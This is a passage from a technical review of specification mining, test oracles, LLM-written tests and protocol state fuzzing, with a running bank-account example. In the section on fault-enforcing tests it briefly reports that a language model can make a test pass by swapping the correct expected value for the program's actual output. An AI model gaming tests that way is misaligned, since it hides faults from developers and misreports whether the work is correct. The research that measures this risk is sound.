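| The program broke the rule and passed its tests | 4,303 | Rejected |
| The program crashed during call A or call B | 261 | Kept |
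| Both calls finished, but a test failed later | 476 | Kept |

Only 737 rules, or 9%, survived, so fitting the recorded runs was very weak evidence that the program needed a rule. Some of the rejections are doubtful, though. In 1,845 cases the program failed before it reached call B, so it clearly needed call A for something, and Gabel and Su are less confident about these rejections. They are more confident about the 4,303 rules that the program broke without failing a test, and they found no mistakes in the 25 they checked by hand. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 11%, which would mean almost 500 wrongly rejected rules.

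The method also depends on how the tests define correct behavior. By default, the tool runs the original program on random inputs, records the outputs and treats them as correct. Suppose a bank's program should calculate a fee from the balance before a withdrawal but calculates it afterwards. Reversing the two steps would fix the fault, but the fee would no longer match the recorded one, so the test would fail and the tool would keep the faulty order as a likely requirement. If no test checked the fee, the tool would reject that order as a requirement. In either case, the tool could not detect that the order was wrong.

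The method therefore separates orders that affect the program's current behavior from orders that don't. This improves on a list of everything that happened to be true, but it captures intent only as well as the tests do. A user who knows the right fee can supply a test that checks it. Gabel and Su acknowledge that the approach is circular, since judging correctness exactly would require the complete specification that the miner was supposed to provide.

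In *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009), Le Goues and Weimer looked for evidence of intent in the history of the code. They argued that code is a poor guide to correct behavior if it was copied from elsewhere, changes often or seldom runs. Their miner finds rules of the form "b must follow a" by tracing possible paths through source code. It weighs each path using such clues, and it learns how much each clue should count from rules that people had already judged valid or invalid. The most informative clue was how often a path was likely to run. Whether the last person to edit a line was a frequent contributor made no measurable difference.

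On seven Java programs with 866,000 lines in total, an older miner produced 13 valid rules and 2,508 false ones. The most cautious version of Le Goues and Weimer's new miner produced 20 valid rules and one false one. That result is unusually good, but with only 21 rules, the long-run share of false ones could still be above 20%. Le Goues and Weimer also decided by hand which rules were valid. Their method needs the source code and its revision history, which may be available to a team that has inherited an undocumented program but not to someone testing a remote service.

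### Usefulness for finding faults

Le Goues and Weimer counted 265 methods that broke the 20 valid rules and treated them as bugs, though the programs' developers might have disagreed. *How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 17 papers on mining rules for Java and found only two that reported confirming bugs with developers. Legunsen and colleagues did ask developers in their own study.

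Legunsen and colleagues ran the tests of 200 open-source Java projects while a tool checked for violations of 199 rules about the standard Java library. Other researchers had written 182 of these rules by hand, based on sentences in the official documentation with words like "must" and "should". The other 17 came from a specification miner. Legunsen and colleagues inspected violations, discussed the ones they disagreed about, and sent developers a proposed fix for each apparent new bug.

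| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations found | 5,263 | 1,141 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False-alarm rate, excluding the unclassified | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |

The 114 real violations traced back to 97 bugs, because several violations could share one cause. Developers had already fixed two of the bugs, and the researchers reported the other 95. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, the later journal version by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, puts the number fixed or accepted at 76.

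Finding that many bugs in working projects is a substantial result, but most of them came from very few rules. In the 2016 count, 49 of the 74 accepted fixes came from a single rule about flushing a data stream (sending on any data still waiting in it) before reading its contents. Developers did not always accept a fix because they saw a fault. One doubted that a fix was necessary but accepted it because "this will cause no harm". Inspecting the violations and preparing the reports took an estimated 1,200 hours, or nearly 13 hours per reported bug.

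A rule can reflect a real intention and still be a poor test oracle. The hand-written rules in this study came from documentation, so they had an outside reference that mined rules lack, yet more than four in five of their classified violations were false alarms. One well-known rule requires a program to check whether a collection has another item before taking the next one. Of its 154 classified violations, 150 were false alarms, often because the program had already ensured in another way that the collection was not empty. The rule had a sensible purpose but allowed only one way of achieving it. Two other rules produced about a fifth of all the false alarms because harmless habits, such as closing a stream that was already closed, violated them.

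The figure for mined rules calls for more caution because it comes from only 17 rules, all from the same miner. It is fairly precise for those rules. If the 190 classified violations were a simple random sample, the share of real bugs would probably lie between about 0.6% and 5%. But the published rates imply that one rule, about taking items from a collection, produced 103 of the 190 violations. Leaving that rule out reduces the sample to 16 rules but hardly changes the result, since 85 of the other 87 violations were also false alarms.

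Legunsen and colleagues selected those rules from the 223 that the miner had produced. After a brief inspection, they discarded 206 that were too large to understand, concerned only window-interface libraries or imposed pointless orderings. The full set might well have done worse. Three of the four real bugs found with the mined rules were also found with hand-written rules.

The study therefore gives good evidence that these mined rules were nearly useless for finding faults in other people's projects. It can't establish a false-alarm rate for mining in general, or for rules mined from one version of a system and checked against the next. Three years later, Legunsen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 larger projects, using only hand-written rules, and found a false-alarm rate of 85.95%. This strengthens the earlier result only for rules taken from documentation.

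By the time of the 2016 paper, developers had rejected three of the proposed fixes. One fix added a lock to XStream, a library that converts Java objects to XML, because the code read a shared collection without one. The developer replied that the lock was not needed because XStream's documentation tells users not to share the library between threads while setting it up. The monitored rule had correctly identified a missing lock, but only someone who knew about this restriction could tell that the lock was unnecessary.

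## Do language models recover intent or repeat the code?

XStream's documentation contains a restriction that made the missing lock harmless, but Daikon and the trace miners could not have used this information. A language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, can take such text as input, along with code, comments, names, error messages and existing tests. Its training data also included many similar programs.

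An undocumented program still contains traces of documentation in the names its programmers chose. Just from a function called "withdraw" and a variable called "balance", a model can propose that a balance never falls below zero, because bank-account programs often refuse overdrafts. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) points to the same two advantages, descriptive names and similarity to code from training. Both come from outside the recorded runs, so they could serve as a weak external reference, but they indicate only what programs of this kind usually do.

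### Hiding the names

To measure how much names matter, Konstantinou and colleagues gave four models 1,000 tests that developers had written for open-source Java projects. They asked the models to judge whether an assertion, the line that states a test's expected result, was correct. They then gave the tests and variables numbered names such as "test0" and "var0". Each row below shows the prompt for which renaming lowered that model's accuracy the most.

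| Model | Original names | Tests and variables renamed | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 47.1% | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.0% | 28.7% | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.9% | 39.7% | 10.2 |
| Codestral | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |

In all four rows, renaming the variables hurt performance more than renaming the tests. The program code kept its original names, so the experiment probably understates how much the models depend on names.

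*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that after a program's own variables and methods lost their names, a model that had summarized the code's purpose instead described it line by line. Models also became worse at predicting what code would do when run, although the names don't affect that.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested models on recognizing standard algorithms. Random names lowered recall by only 4 to 5 percentage points and improved precision, possibly because a method misleadingly called "sort" no longer confused the models. *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) found no significant loss for GPT-4o models on student programs with scrambled variable names, while a method based on the older CodeBERT model lost around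 20%.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A sorting algorithm or a student exercise is recognizable from its structure, because thousands of other programs share it. A company's rule for calculating a late fee may exist nowhere else, so its name could be the only clue to its purpose.

Names can also be wrong. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code. It also cites earlier work in which misleading names harmed code analysis more than random names did. Old software is likely to contain misleading names. If a programmer changed a daily withdrawal limit to a monthly one but left the variable called "daily_limit", a model could easily state the wrong rule.

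### The pull of faulty code

Names and training may suggest the intended behavior, but the model usually sees the code too. Konstantinou and colleagues tested which has more influence by showing models the same correct assertion once with correct code and once with a fault inserted in the code. A model that judged by intent would accept the assertion both times. With a prompt that included the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the assertions alongside correct code but 47% alongside faulty code. DeepSeek V3 fell from 55% to 39%. Across four models and three prompts, the drop was between 6 and 16 percentage points.

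The models did better at rejecting wrong assertions, and rejected at least 77% of them when the code was also faulty. This is weak evidence that they inferred the intended behavior despite the faults. The wrong assertions were failed attempts from another part of the study and did not restate the inserted faults, and the general-purpose models tended to reject assertions in general. The models are also old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

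The models' assertions were at least as useful as conventional ones for detecting later changes. They caught slightly more artificial faults than EvoSuite's, which record a program's current outputs as the expected ones.

### Tests that protect a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed the problem into working projects. They used 145 pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers propose to merge into a project. The requests came from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The experiment simulated a developer who submits a faulty change and accepts whatever tests a model writes for it:

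1. The researchers made small changes to the functions in each pull request, such as replacing one comparison or constant with another. This produced 60,780 altered versions.
2. They discarded every version that the project's own tests caught, because a developer would have noticed the fault.
3. They kept a remaining version only if Claude Haiku 4.5, given both the original and the altered function, could write a test that told them apart within eight attempts.
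4. They gave the same model the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version. The model wrote a test and could revise it over up to six turns, until it passed on the faulty code.
5. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
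| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test required that error, so it passed and did not reveal the fault. A person would probably find it odd for a function to fail on its default settings.

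These figures depend heavily on the rule for accepting tests. Existing tools keep a test only if it passes on the code the model was given. When that code is faulty, the rule excludes every fault-revealing test. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept those that still failed after the last revision. Under the usual rule, the share of fault-enforcing tests would have risen to 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

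Revision may also have turned some tests that reveal bugs into tests that enforce them because, as Liang and colleagues warn, a model can make a test pass by replacing the correct expected value with the program's output. The experiment can't separate this effect from the model's own tendency to treat the code as correct. The earlier experiment with assertions had no revision rule and still found that tendency, so the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

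The choice of faults also affects the results. The third step ensured that the model could detect every fault when it had the correct version for comparison. Many of the faults it later revealed were obvious and unrealistic, so Charoosaei and colleagues consider their share of revealing tests optimistic. Real faults can also be subtler than a changed comparison. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) uses recent real bugs instead, including a copy operation in the Java library Jsoup that did not make a fully separate copy. The percentages depend on artificial faults and one small model, and the 95% interval for SciPy alone runs from 8% to 26%. The finding that enforcing tests outnumbered revealing ones is better supported, since it held in all three projects and for every common type of fault.

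To follow the tests over time, the researchers put each fault back into later versions of the project. At the end, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Almost all the others were dropped from the study because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of the 2,480 tests came to detect the fault. Such tests don't correct themselves, but the experiment can't show how long a real fault would last, because nobody was trying to fix the reinserted ones. The projects' own later tests would have caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A developer who then corrected the code would get a false alarm from the generated test.

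Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a July 2026 follow-up study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, who found that writing tests from faulty code lowered the tests' fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

### Recognizing the intent but describing the code

A fault-enforcing test doesn't show whether the model missed the fault or noticed it and followed the code anyway. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, could investigate this because they used DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to write contracts for a collection of C programs, most of them small or well known. Each program had a correct and a faulty version, with and without meaningful function names, and the model wrote three contracts for each version.

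In nearly 600 answers, the model failed to identify a program's purpose only three times, always when the program was faulty and its function names were hidden. It noticed the fault in 110 of 150 answers about faulty programs with their original function names, and hiding the names made little difference. It did worst on famous but intricate programs, noticing the fault in only 9 of 30 answers. For one of these programs, Kahan's method for adding decimal numbers with less rounding error, most of the reasoning was about what a contract could usefully specify.

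The model did not specify the right behavior even when it noticed a fault. In every piece of reasoning that Granberry and colleagues examined, the model stated that it would describe the code as given. One program was meant to check whether a word is a palindrome, but an off-by-one error made it compare the first letter with the marker that ends the text instead of with the last letter. The model identified this error but still wrote a contract for the faulty comparison.

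The researchers had originally asked for a description of the program's functional behavior, so this was a reasonable reading of the instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that the code might contain bugs and that the contract should express the intended behavior, the contracts moved closer to the intent. They don't report how often this worked. In their introduction, they say that such models almost always targeted the intended behavior, but the detailed results support this only for recognizing a program's purpose.

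Testers should therefore specify which kind of specification they want. But a prompt can only bring out expectations the model has already learned. Any model can have learned what a palindrome is, but an insurer's premium formula may be known only to the insurer. A model asked for intent might also "correct" an unusual rule that the developers wanted, such as a permitted overdraft.

### Hiding the code from the model

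If seeing the code leads the model to repeat the code's faults, one might withhold the code. Liu and colleagues, whose model wrote the deposit contract from tests and recorded values, did so to protect confidential software. For each contract that the model, GPT-5.4, proposed, they searched the implementation for a run that broke the contract, following each loop for at most five repetitions. They also checked whether the contract allowed every recorded run. If either check failed, the model could try again, with up to three rounds in total.

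Eleven of 22 small Java tasks passed both checks, seven of them in the first round. In nine of the others, the contract used valid features of the specification language that the checker did not support. In the last two, the checker reported a violation without a usable example, so the model lacked the information to identify what was wrong. The failures therefore reflect the checker's limitations more than the model's ability to infer contracts.

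The successes are also hard to interpret. Task names such as "bubbleSort" and "convertToFahrenheit" reveal what a method should do, and the model may have seen these tasks or similar code in training. Another model wrote the tests. Liu and colleagues plan to hide the names and try the model on confidential industrial software, which would show how much it can learn from the runs themselves.

Withholding the code also doesn't provide an independent standard for correct behavior, because the checks treat the implementation as correct. Suppose the model proposes that a withdrawal never leaves a balance below zero. The checker runs the faulty bank function, finds that taking 60 from 40 leaves −20, and reports an error in the contract. The model can then drop the rule or limit the contract to withdrawals that don't exceed the balance. Either version can pass, but neither requires the function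 to refuse the withdrawal.

High scores in other studies need the same caution. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has a model improve postconditions over several rounds of feedback and reports 99.4% correctness on 164 Python problems. A postcondition counts as correct if it holds on all the tests that the given function passes. The given functions were reference solutions, so matching their behavior was close to matching the intent. If a function were faulty and the tests recorded its outputs, a postcondition that restated the fault would also count as correct.

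### Taking intent from text about a change

A more independent source is text that people wrote about what the software should do. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language* (2026) keeps the inputs of generated tests but has the model write the expected results from a description of the task, to avoid copying faults from the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote oracles from requirements alone, and these agreed more with the requirements than with the program. However, the researchers had written those requirements by comparing ten real bugs with their fixes, and someone with an undocumented system has no fixed version to compare.

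Many projects without a full specification have explanations of individual changes. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that uses these explanations. Testora generates tests for a pull request, runs them on the code before and after the change, and looks for different outputs. A language model then compares each difference with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It also checks whether the difference is noteworthy, whether chance could explain it, and whether the test used the software properly.

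A SciPy pull request was supposed to add support for another kind of array to a function that calculates entropy. The same input gave 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after. The pull request's description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora reported the difference as unintended. The developers later confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Testora found 19 regressions (changes that broke something) and 11 changes that unintentionally fixed a bug. On a labeled set of 164 differences, 25 of them unintended, its precision was 58% and its recall was 60%. When the model had to answer only whether a difference was intended, recall rose to 91% but precision fell to 24%.

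Testora can't detect a change that fails to have its intended effect, because the outputs before and after are then the same. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a pull request's text into assertions about both versions of the code. If a change should make a function return one more than before, the tool asserts that the new result equals the old result plus one. For a pull request about web addresses for files, it inferred that the new version should accept addresses beginning with "file://" and then tried "FILE://". Both versions rejected the capital letters, so Testora could not have found the bug.

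On 400 pull requests, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct. Of those, 17 identified faults in code and 7 identified misleading descriptions. Developers confirmed all 12 of the code faults that were previously unknown. Testora gave 22 warnings on the same set, and 7 were correct. More than half of PatchGuru's false alarms came from unrealistic inputs. PatchGuru handles only changes to a single function, and it produced no usable oracle for 64 of the pull requests.

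Both tools look for faults that a change introduces. PatchGuru assumes that the old version is correct and treats any assertion that fails on it as a mistake by the model. If a bank's code already failed to refuse overdrafts and a pull request added a withdrawal fee, PatchGuru could check the fee, but it would treat allowing overdrafts as behavior to preserve.

Without any text about a change, Testora could still list the differences but would have little basis for sorting them, and PatchGuru would lose its main source of assertions. A model would have to rely on the names, screen labels, error messages and old tests that people left in the software. Some of these are strong clues. For example, if the bank's program contains the message "insufficient funds" but never displays it, someone probably meant the program to refuse overdrafts. Without such clues, the model's only basis for a rule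 is what similar programs usually do. A person then has to confirm the rule, but the students who judged Daikon's output often accepted wrong rules even when they could see the code.

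## How can a record of actual behavior expose a fault?

The learned model of the file server has five states, and in one of them a logged-out user can read files. But a tester can recognize this as a fault only by comparing the model with an outside reference, such as a policy that reading requires a login.

Testers have several such references to choose from:

| Reference | What it requires | What it misses |
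|---|---|---|
| Written standard | A document that covers this kind of system | Faults in areas that the document leaves open |
| General safety property | A rule that holds for many systems | Errors in rules peculiar to this one |
| Another implementation | A second system that does the same job | Faults that both systems share |
| Earlier version | A copy that still runs | Faults that were always there |
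| Majority of similar code or runs | Many examples, most of them right | Faults that most examples share |
| A reader's surprise | Someone who knows what to expect | Faults that look normal or get lost in detail |

Much of the best evidence comes from security protocols, which have public standards and many separate implementations.

### Looking for extra paths

TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a handshake. In a common form it has five steps:

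1. The client sends a hello message listing the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server replies with its choice and a certificate that identifies it. It may also request a certificate from the client.
3. The client sends key material, from which both sides calculate secret keys.
4. The client sends a "change cipher" message, which announces that it will encrypt everything from now on.
5. The client sends a "finished" message containing a code calculated from the whole handshake. The server checks the code, which should reveal any tampering, and replies with its own change-cipher and finished messages.

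The two sides can then exchange application data, such as web pages.

de Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), learned models of nine TLS implementations, using a mapper to build the real messages. The server models had 6 to 16 states, and most took less than an hour to learn. The researchers then inspected each model by hand. They looked first for unexpected paths to a successful exchange of application data, then for unnecessary states and strange error messages. They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations, and each flaw left a different kind of trace.

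In JSSE, Java's standard TLS library, the fault showed up as an extra path through the handshake. A client could skip the change-cipher message, and the server would still complete the handshake. The server encrypted its own messages but accepted unencrypted ones from the client. An attacker could exploit this with a rogue client library that leaves out the message. The applications at both ends would treat the connection as secure, while anyone intercepting the traffic could read and alter what the client sent.

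GnuTLS had an extra, parallel set of states, which the server entered if a client sent a "heartbeat", a message that keeps a connection alive, during the handshake. The handshake then appeared to continue but failed at the finished message. The researchers found the cause in the source code. The server was collecting the handshake messages to check the final code, and the heartbeat emptied its collection. When the researchers emptied the client's collection at the same moment, the handshake succeeded, but the final code no longer protected the earlier messages. An attacker would find it hard to get this timing right.

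After a complete handshake, a second change-cipher message caused the OpenSSL server to reject everything that followed, with an error message indicating wrong encryption. The researchers investigated the error and found that OpenSSL had started using the same keys in both directions.

An extra path is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a flaw. The library mbed TLS had several unexpected paths to application data, none of which seemed exploitable. de Ruiter and Poll argue that a security protocol should still have no superfluous behavior. That rule is sensible for software that must reject anything unexpected. It would work badly for an old business application, where an odd path may be a special case that some customer depends on.

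The TLS standard was also an incomplete reference. It describes the protocol in prose, without an official state machine, and leaves developers much freedom in how they handle errors. One implementation, nqsb-TLS, sent its change-cipher message before receiving the client's finished message, while all the others waited. The researchers treated this difference as an ambiguity in the standard, not as a fault.

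The method also checks only the order of messages, so it would have missed the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed and any mistake in reading a certificate. It would not find a backdoor that opens after a client sends the same message 100 times.

### When a model is too large to read

DTLS is a variant of TLS for connections on which messages can get lost or arrive out of order. Its servers have to tolerate more irregularities, so their models are larger. In *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (2020), Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues studied thirteen implementations, including two versions of some libraries. The models averaged 25 states, compared with 9 for TLS. To make the models readable, the researchers wrote a script that removes every state from which the handshake can no longer finish. This cut the model of the PionDTLS library from 66 states to 11.

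They found four serious vulnerabilities, the worst again in JSSE. A server can require a client to prove its identity by sending a certificate and then a signature, made with a private key, to show that the certificate is its own. The learned model showed that the server accepted a client that sent its key material before its certificate and omitted the signature. Certificates are usually not secret, so an attacker could have logged in as another user by sending a copy of that user's certificate. Java's ordinary TLS connections had the same flaw, and Oracle released a patch in January 2020.

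An incomplete model can expose a fault. The learner had not finished the JSSE model after two days, but the researchers could still try the suspicious sequence on the real server. The choice of configuration mattered more than finishing the model, because several of the JSSE bugs appeared only when the server required client certificates.

Reading models by eye is slow, and even experts overlook things. Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, in *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* (2023), automated the search in three steps:

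1. They described each kind of fault as a small state machine, called a bug pattern. For example, one pattern matches any handshake in which the server requests a certificate and then finishes without receiving one.
2. The tool combined each pattern with the learned model to find sequences that match the pattern and that, according to the model, the system allows.
3. The tool ran these sequences on the real system until one of them showed the fault or it reached a limit.

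On the DTLS server models from 2020, the tool found all 22 faults that the earlier study had reported. This was a weak test, since the researchers had written patterns for exactly those faults. But the tool also found seven faults that people had missed in the same models, including two of kinds the researchers had already recognized in other implementations. On DTLS clients, 16 patterns revealed 66 new faults, counting each of the 16 tested versions separately. Two of the 66 were vulnerabilities.

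A catalog of known faults can't cover every possible fault. The alternative is one large pattern that describes every permitted sequence and reports any departure. In principle this catches all ordering faults, but it is slow and does little to show which rule the system broke. For one client, the large pattern needed 26,965 test sequences and half a day to confirm seven faults. Patterns for specific faults confirmed the same seven with one sequence each, in less than half a minute.

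Developers also sometimes violate a standard deliberately. The SSH protocol requires users to request the authentication service before they authenticate, but the server Dropbear lets them skip this request. Its lead developer said this was intentional because the request made no difference to the rest of the session.

### Correct sequences as a reference for live servers

These studies all ran the software in a laboratory. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, learned models of servers on the open internet without knowing what software the servers ran or how it was configured. They needed an automatic way to judge more than a thousand models, and they rejected the catalog of bug patterns partly because it finds only faults that someone has listed. They also showed that a pattern can miss a fault it was meant to find. Some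 patterns start over whenever the server sends a hello, to allow for a legitimate new handshake. If a bug makes the server send a hello at the wrong moment, such a pattern starts over and misses the violation it was tracking.

Their reference was a set of correct message sequences, which they call "happy flows". The analysis works as follows:

1. Find the error states, which are those that no further message can leave.
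2. Start at the model's first state and apply a list of rules, taken from the TLS standards, about which message may follow which. Mark every state and transition that belongs to a valid handshake.
3. Report every unmarked transition that does not lead to an error state.
4. Give special attention to paths that leave the valid route and later rejoin it, because they complete a handshake in a way that the standard does not allow.

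The analysis also records the context of each state, such as the messages the client has sent so far. If two valid routes with different contexts lead to the same state, the analysis reports this too, because the server may have failed to record a difference that matters. This approach can reveal a fault without a prior description of it, but someone still has to work out what each departure means.

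The researchers started with 7,337 domains whose owners invite security testing. Of these, 5,851 offered TLS on the usual port, and learning finished for 1,285 of them. Another 19 had partial results worth analyzing, for a total of 1,304 models. Most failures came from servers that responded inconsistently or took too long. When a response conflicted with an earlier one, the learner took a majority vote over seven runs.

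Eleven domains had a serious flaw in transcript integrity, the guarantee that both sides saw the same handshake. Their servers accepted two hello messages in a row and used both to choose the connection's settings, but computed the code in the finished message without the first. An attacker between client and server could therefore insert a hello with extra options without the final check revealing it. All eleven appeared to run the same product, Citrix NetScaler, so they probably share one fault.

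Three other domains also accepted two hellos, but they included both in the code. Tampering would make those handshakes fail, so the same irregular path was harmless there. The researchers needed manual tests to tell the two cases apart. They also manually tested 43 domains that tolerated application data during the handshake, sending half of a web request before the handshake finished and half afterwards. No server answered, which suggests that the servers discarded the early half, but only the source code could confirm this.

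Most departures looked minor. For example, 465 of the 1,304 servers ignored at least one message they should have rejected. These numbers don't show how common such faults are on the web, because the owners had invited testing and most servers never produced a model. A bug in the researchers' own mapper added unnecessary states to 43 models, and someone who looked only for extra states could have blamed the servers.

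### Properties that need no protocol standard

The same study used a much more general reference to find two domains with a flaw called a padding oracle. An older TLS encryption method fills up the last block of each message with padding. If a server reacts differently to bad padding than to other errors, an attacker can send altered copies of an encrypted message and gradually work out its contents. The server is called an oracle because its reactions unintentionally give the attacker information, a different sense of the word from "test oracle".

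The test checks whether the server reacts the same way to every kind of damaged message. Maehren and colleagues added 16 such messages to the input alphabet and looked for differences in the responses. At the two vulnerable domains, a message with valid padding but a wrong authentication code produced an error message, while one with invalid padding made the server close the connection without sending one. The tester doesn't have to know which response is correct, since any difference reveals information. A server might also give the same response to both messages but end up in different states. A learned model can show this, but a handwritten test that checks only the immediate response would miss it.

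"The program should not crash" is an even more general property. One version of TinyDTLS, a library for small devices, crashed if a client began with a change-cipher message. Anyone can recognize that as a fault without reading the DTLS standard.

General properties are useful when no documentation exists, because a tester can reuse them from other systems. Checking that nobody can read files without logging in would expose the file server's fault immediately. But no general property gives the correct late fee for one company's customers. A property can also be wrong for a particular system, such as a server that offers some public files and should let people read them without logging in.

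### Comparing implementations and versions

If two systems are supposed to do the same job, a tester can compare their models without any written rules. Researchers have done this for several network protocols, including 4G mobile communication. A difference between the models doesn't show which system is wrong or whether the difference matters. All nine TLS implementations in the 2015 study had different models, often just because they used different error messages, so comparing any of the 36 possible pairs would have produced differences for someone to sort through.

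Comparison also cannot reveal a fault that both systems share, as Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues point out. If a server asks for a type of certificate that the client doesn't have, the client should send an empty certificate message. In their DTLS study, the clients of GnuTLS, JSSE, MbedTLS, OpenSSL and PionDTLS all sent a certificate of the wrong type instead, so comparing any two of them would have shown no difference on this point. The newer client of another library, Scandium, followed the standard. Comparing it with OpenSSL's client would have shown a difference, but a tester who trusted the better-known library would have blamed Scandium.

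An earlier version of the same system usually makes a closer match. It is also the natural reference when a company replaces old software that nobody fully understands. Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager (2016), in *Refactoring of Legacy Software Using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking*, describe such a replacement at Philips. The company had written a new version of an old power control component. The researchers learned a model of each version, and a separate program searched for input sequences on which the two models disagreed. They then ran each sequence on the real components, with two possible outcomes:

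- If the components gave the same outputs, one of the models was wrong, and the sequence served as a counterexample for the learner.
- If the outputs differed, the engineers had to decide which component to change.

The comparison revealed problems in both the new component and the old one. The team started with a few inputs and gradually added more, correcting the components until the learned models were equivalent. Assuming that the old component was always right would have copied its problems into the new one. Instead, the comparison showed the engineers where the components differed, and they used their own judgment to decide which behavior was correct. If both components had contained the same fault, the comparison would not have revealed it.

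A model of an earlier version can also speed up testing of later ones. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues used a model of JSSE 11.0.1 to look for known kinds of fault in the releases up to 11.0.9. For each release, they confirmed as many faults as with a newly learned model, though sometimes with more tests. For version 11.0.6, confirming six faults took 22 tests instead of six. No release in this series introduced a new fault. An old model could easily miss a new fault, because it describes the system before the change.

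### Contradictions and majorities

Large programs contain many pieces of code that do similar things, so each piece can be partly checked against the others. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) applied this idea to the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. It used source code rather than recorded runs, but addressed the same problem of finding errors without knowing the rules.

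A contradiction in code can expose a fault. One Linux driver checks whether a pointer, which should hold the location of some data, is empty. If it is, the driver uses the empty pointer to print an error message. That step requires a pointer that isn't empty, so the code must be wrong. Another function uses a pointer before checking whether it is empty. Either the check is unnecessary or the earlier use can crash the system. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but a person has to decide what.

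Where the code doesn't contradict itself so plainly, Engler and colleagues relied on the majority. Suppose that programmers usually take a certain lock before using a shared variable. The few uses without the lock may be mistakes, or the usual pattern may be a coincidence. The researchers ranked the suspected errors with the score

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

where n is the number of uses and e is the number that follow the supposed rule. The score is high if there are many examples and few exceptions:

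| Uses of the variable | Uses with the lock | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3.3 |

A person checks the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stops when too many are false alarms. The method found hundreds of bugs, and many of the reports led to fixes in the operating systems. This is strong evidence that deviations are worth checking in a large body of code written by many programmers. The results don't show how many faults the method missed, and the researchers rarely inspected the whole list.

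The ranking assumes, as Engler and colleagues openly state, that "programmers are usually right." That assumption can fail, since most of the X11 programs Ammons studied broke the same guideline.

*Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) presents DIDUCE, a tool that compares a Java program with its own earlier behavior. Like Daikon, DIDUCE learns likely invariants, but it checks them while the program is still running. It starts with the strictest possible rule for each value. When a new value breaks the rule, DIDUCE reports the violation and loosens the rule to allow the new value.

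DIDUCE uses simple rules so that it can handle large programs. For each whole number it tracks, it stores the first value and records which binary digits have never changed. It reports a value that changes one of those digits. In the bank's faulty withdrawal function, the balance stays at zero or above until someone overdraws. Java marks negative numbers with a leading 1 and all others with a leading 0, so the first overdraft changes a digit that had always been 0. DIDUCE would report that overdraft, even though the subtraction rule still holds. It would probably not report later overdrafts, because it would already have loosened its rule to let that digit change.

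DIDUCE helped find the causes of errors in four large Java programs. Hangal and Lam estimate that one of these causes, a timing fault in JSSE, would have taken an experienced programmer more than two days to find. But the tool relies on the early part of a run, or a separate set of training runs, being free of bugs. For example, if a customer overdraws an account during training, DIDUCE accepts negative balances without warning. Hangal and Lam also note that a reported change may be a rare but correct case.

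Both methods miss a fault that is present in every example they compare. Engler's method needs at least one piece of code that differs from the rest. A comparison can expose the difference if the bank's transfer function refuses overdrafts and its withdrawal function doesn't, but it finds nothing if both functions allow them. DIDUCE likewise needs earlier runs without the fault. If the program has charged the wrong fee since the first run, DIDUCE treats that fee as normal. If a programmer later corrects one copy of the faulty code, the correction stands out as the deviation.

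### A reader's surprise

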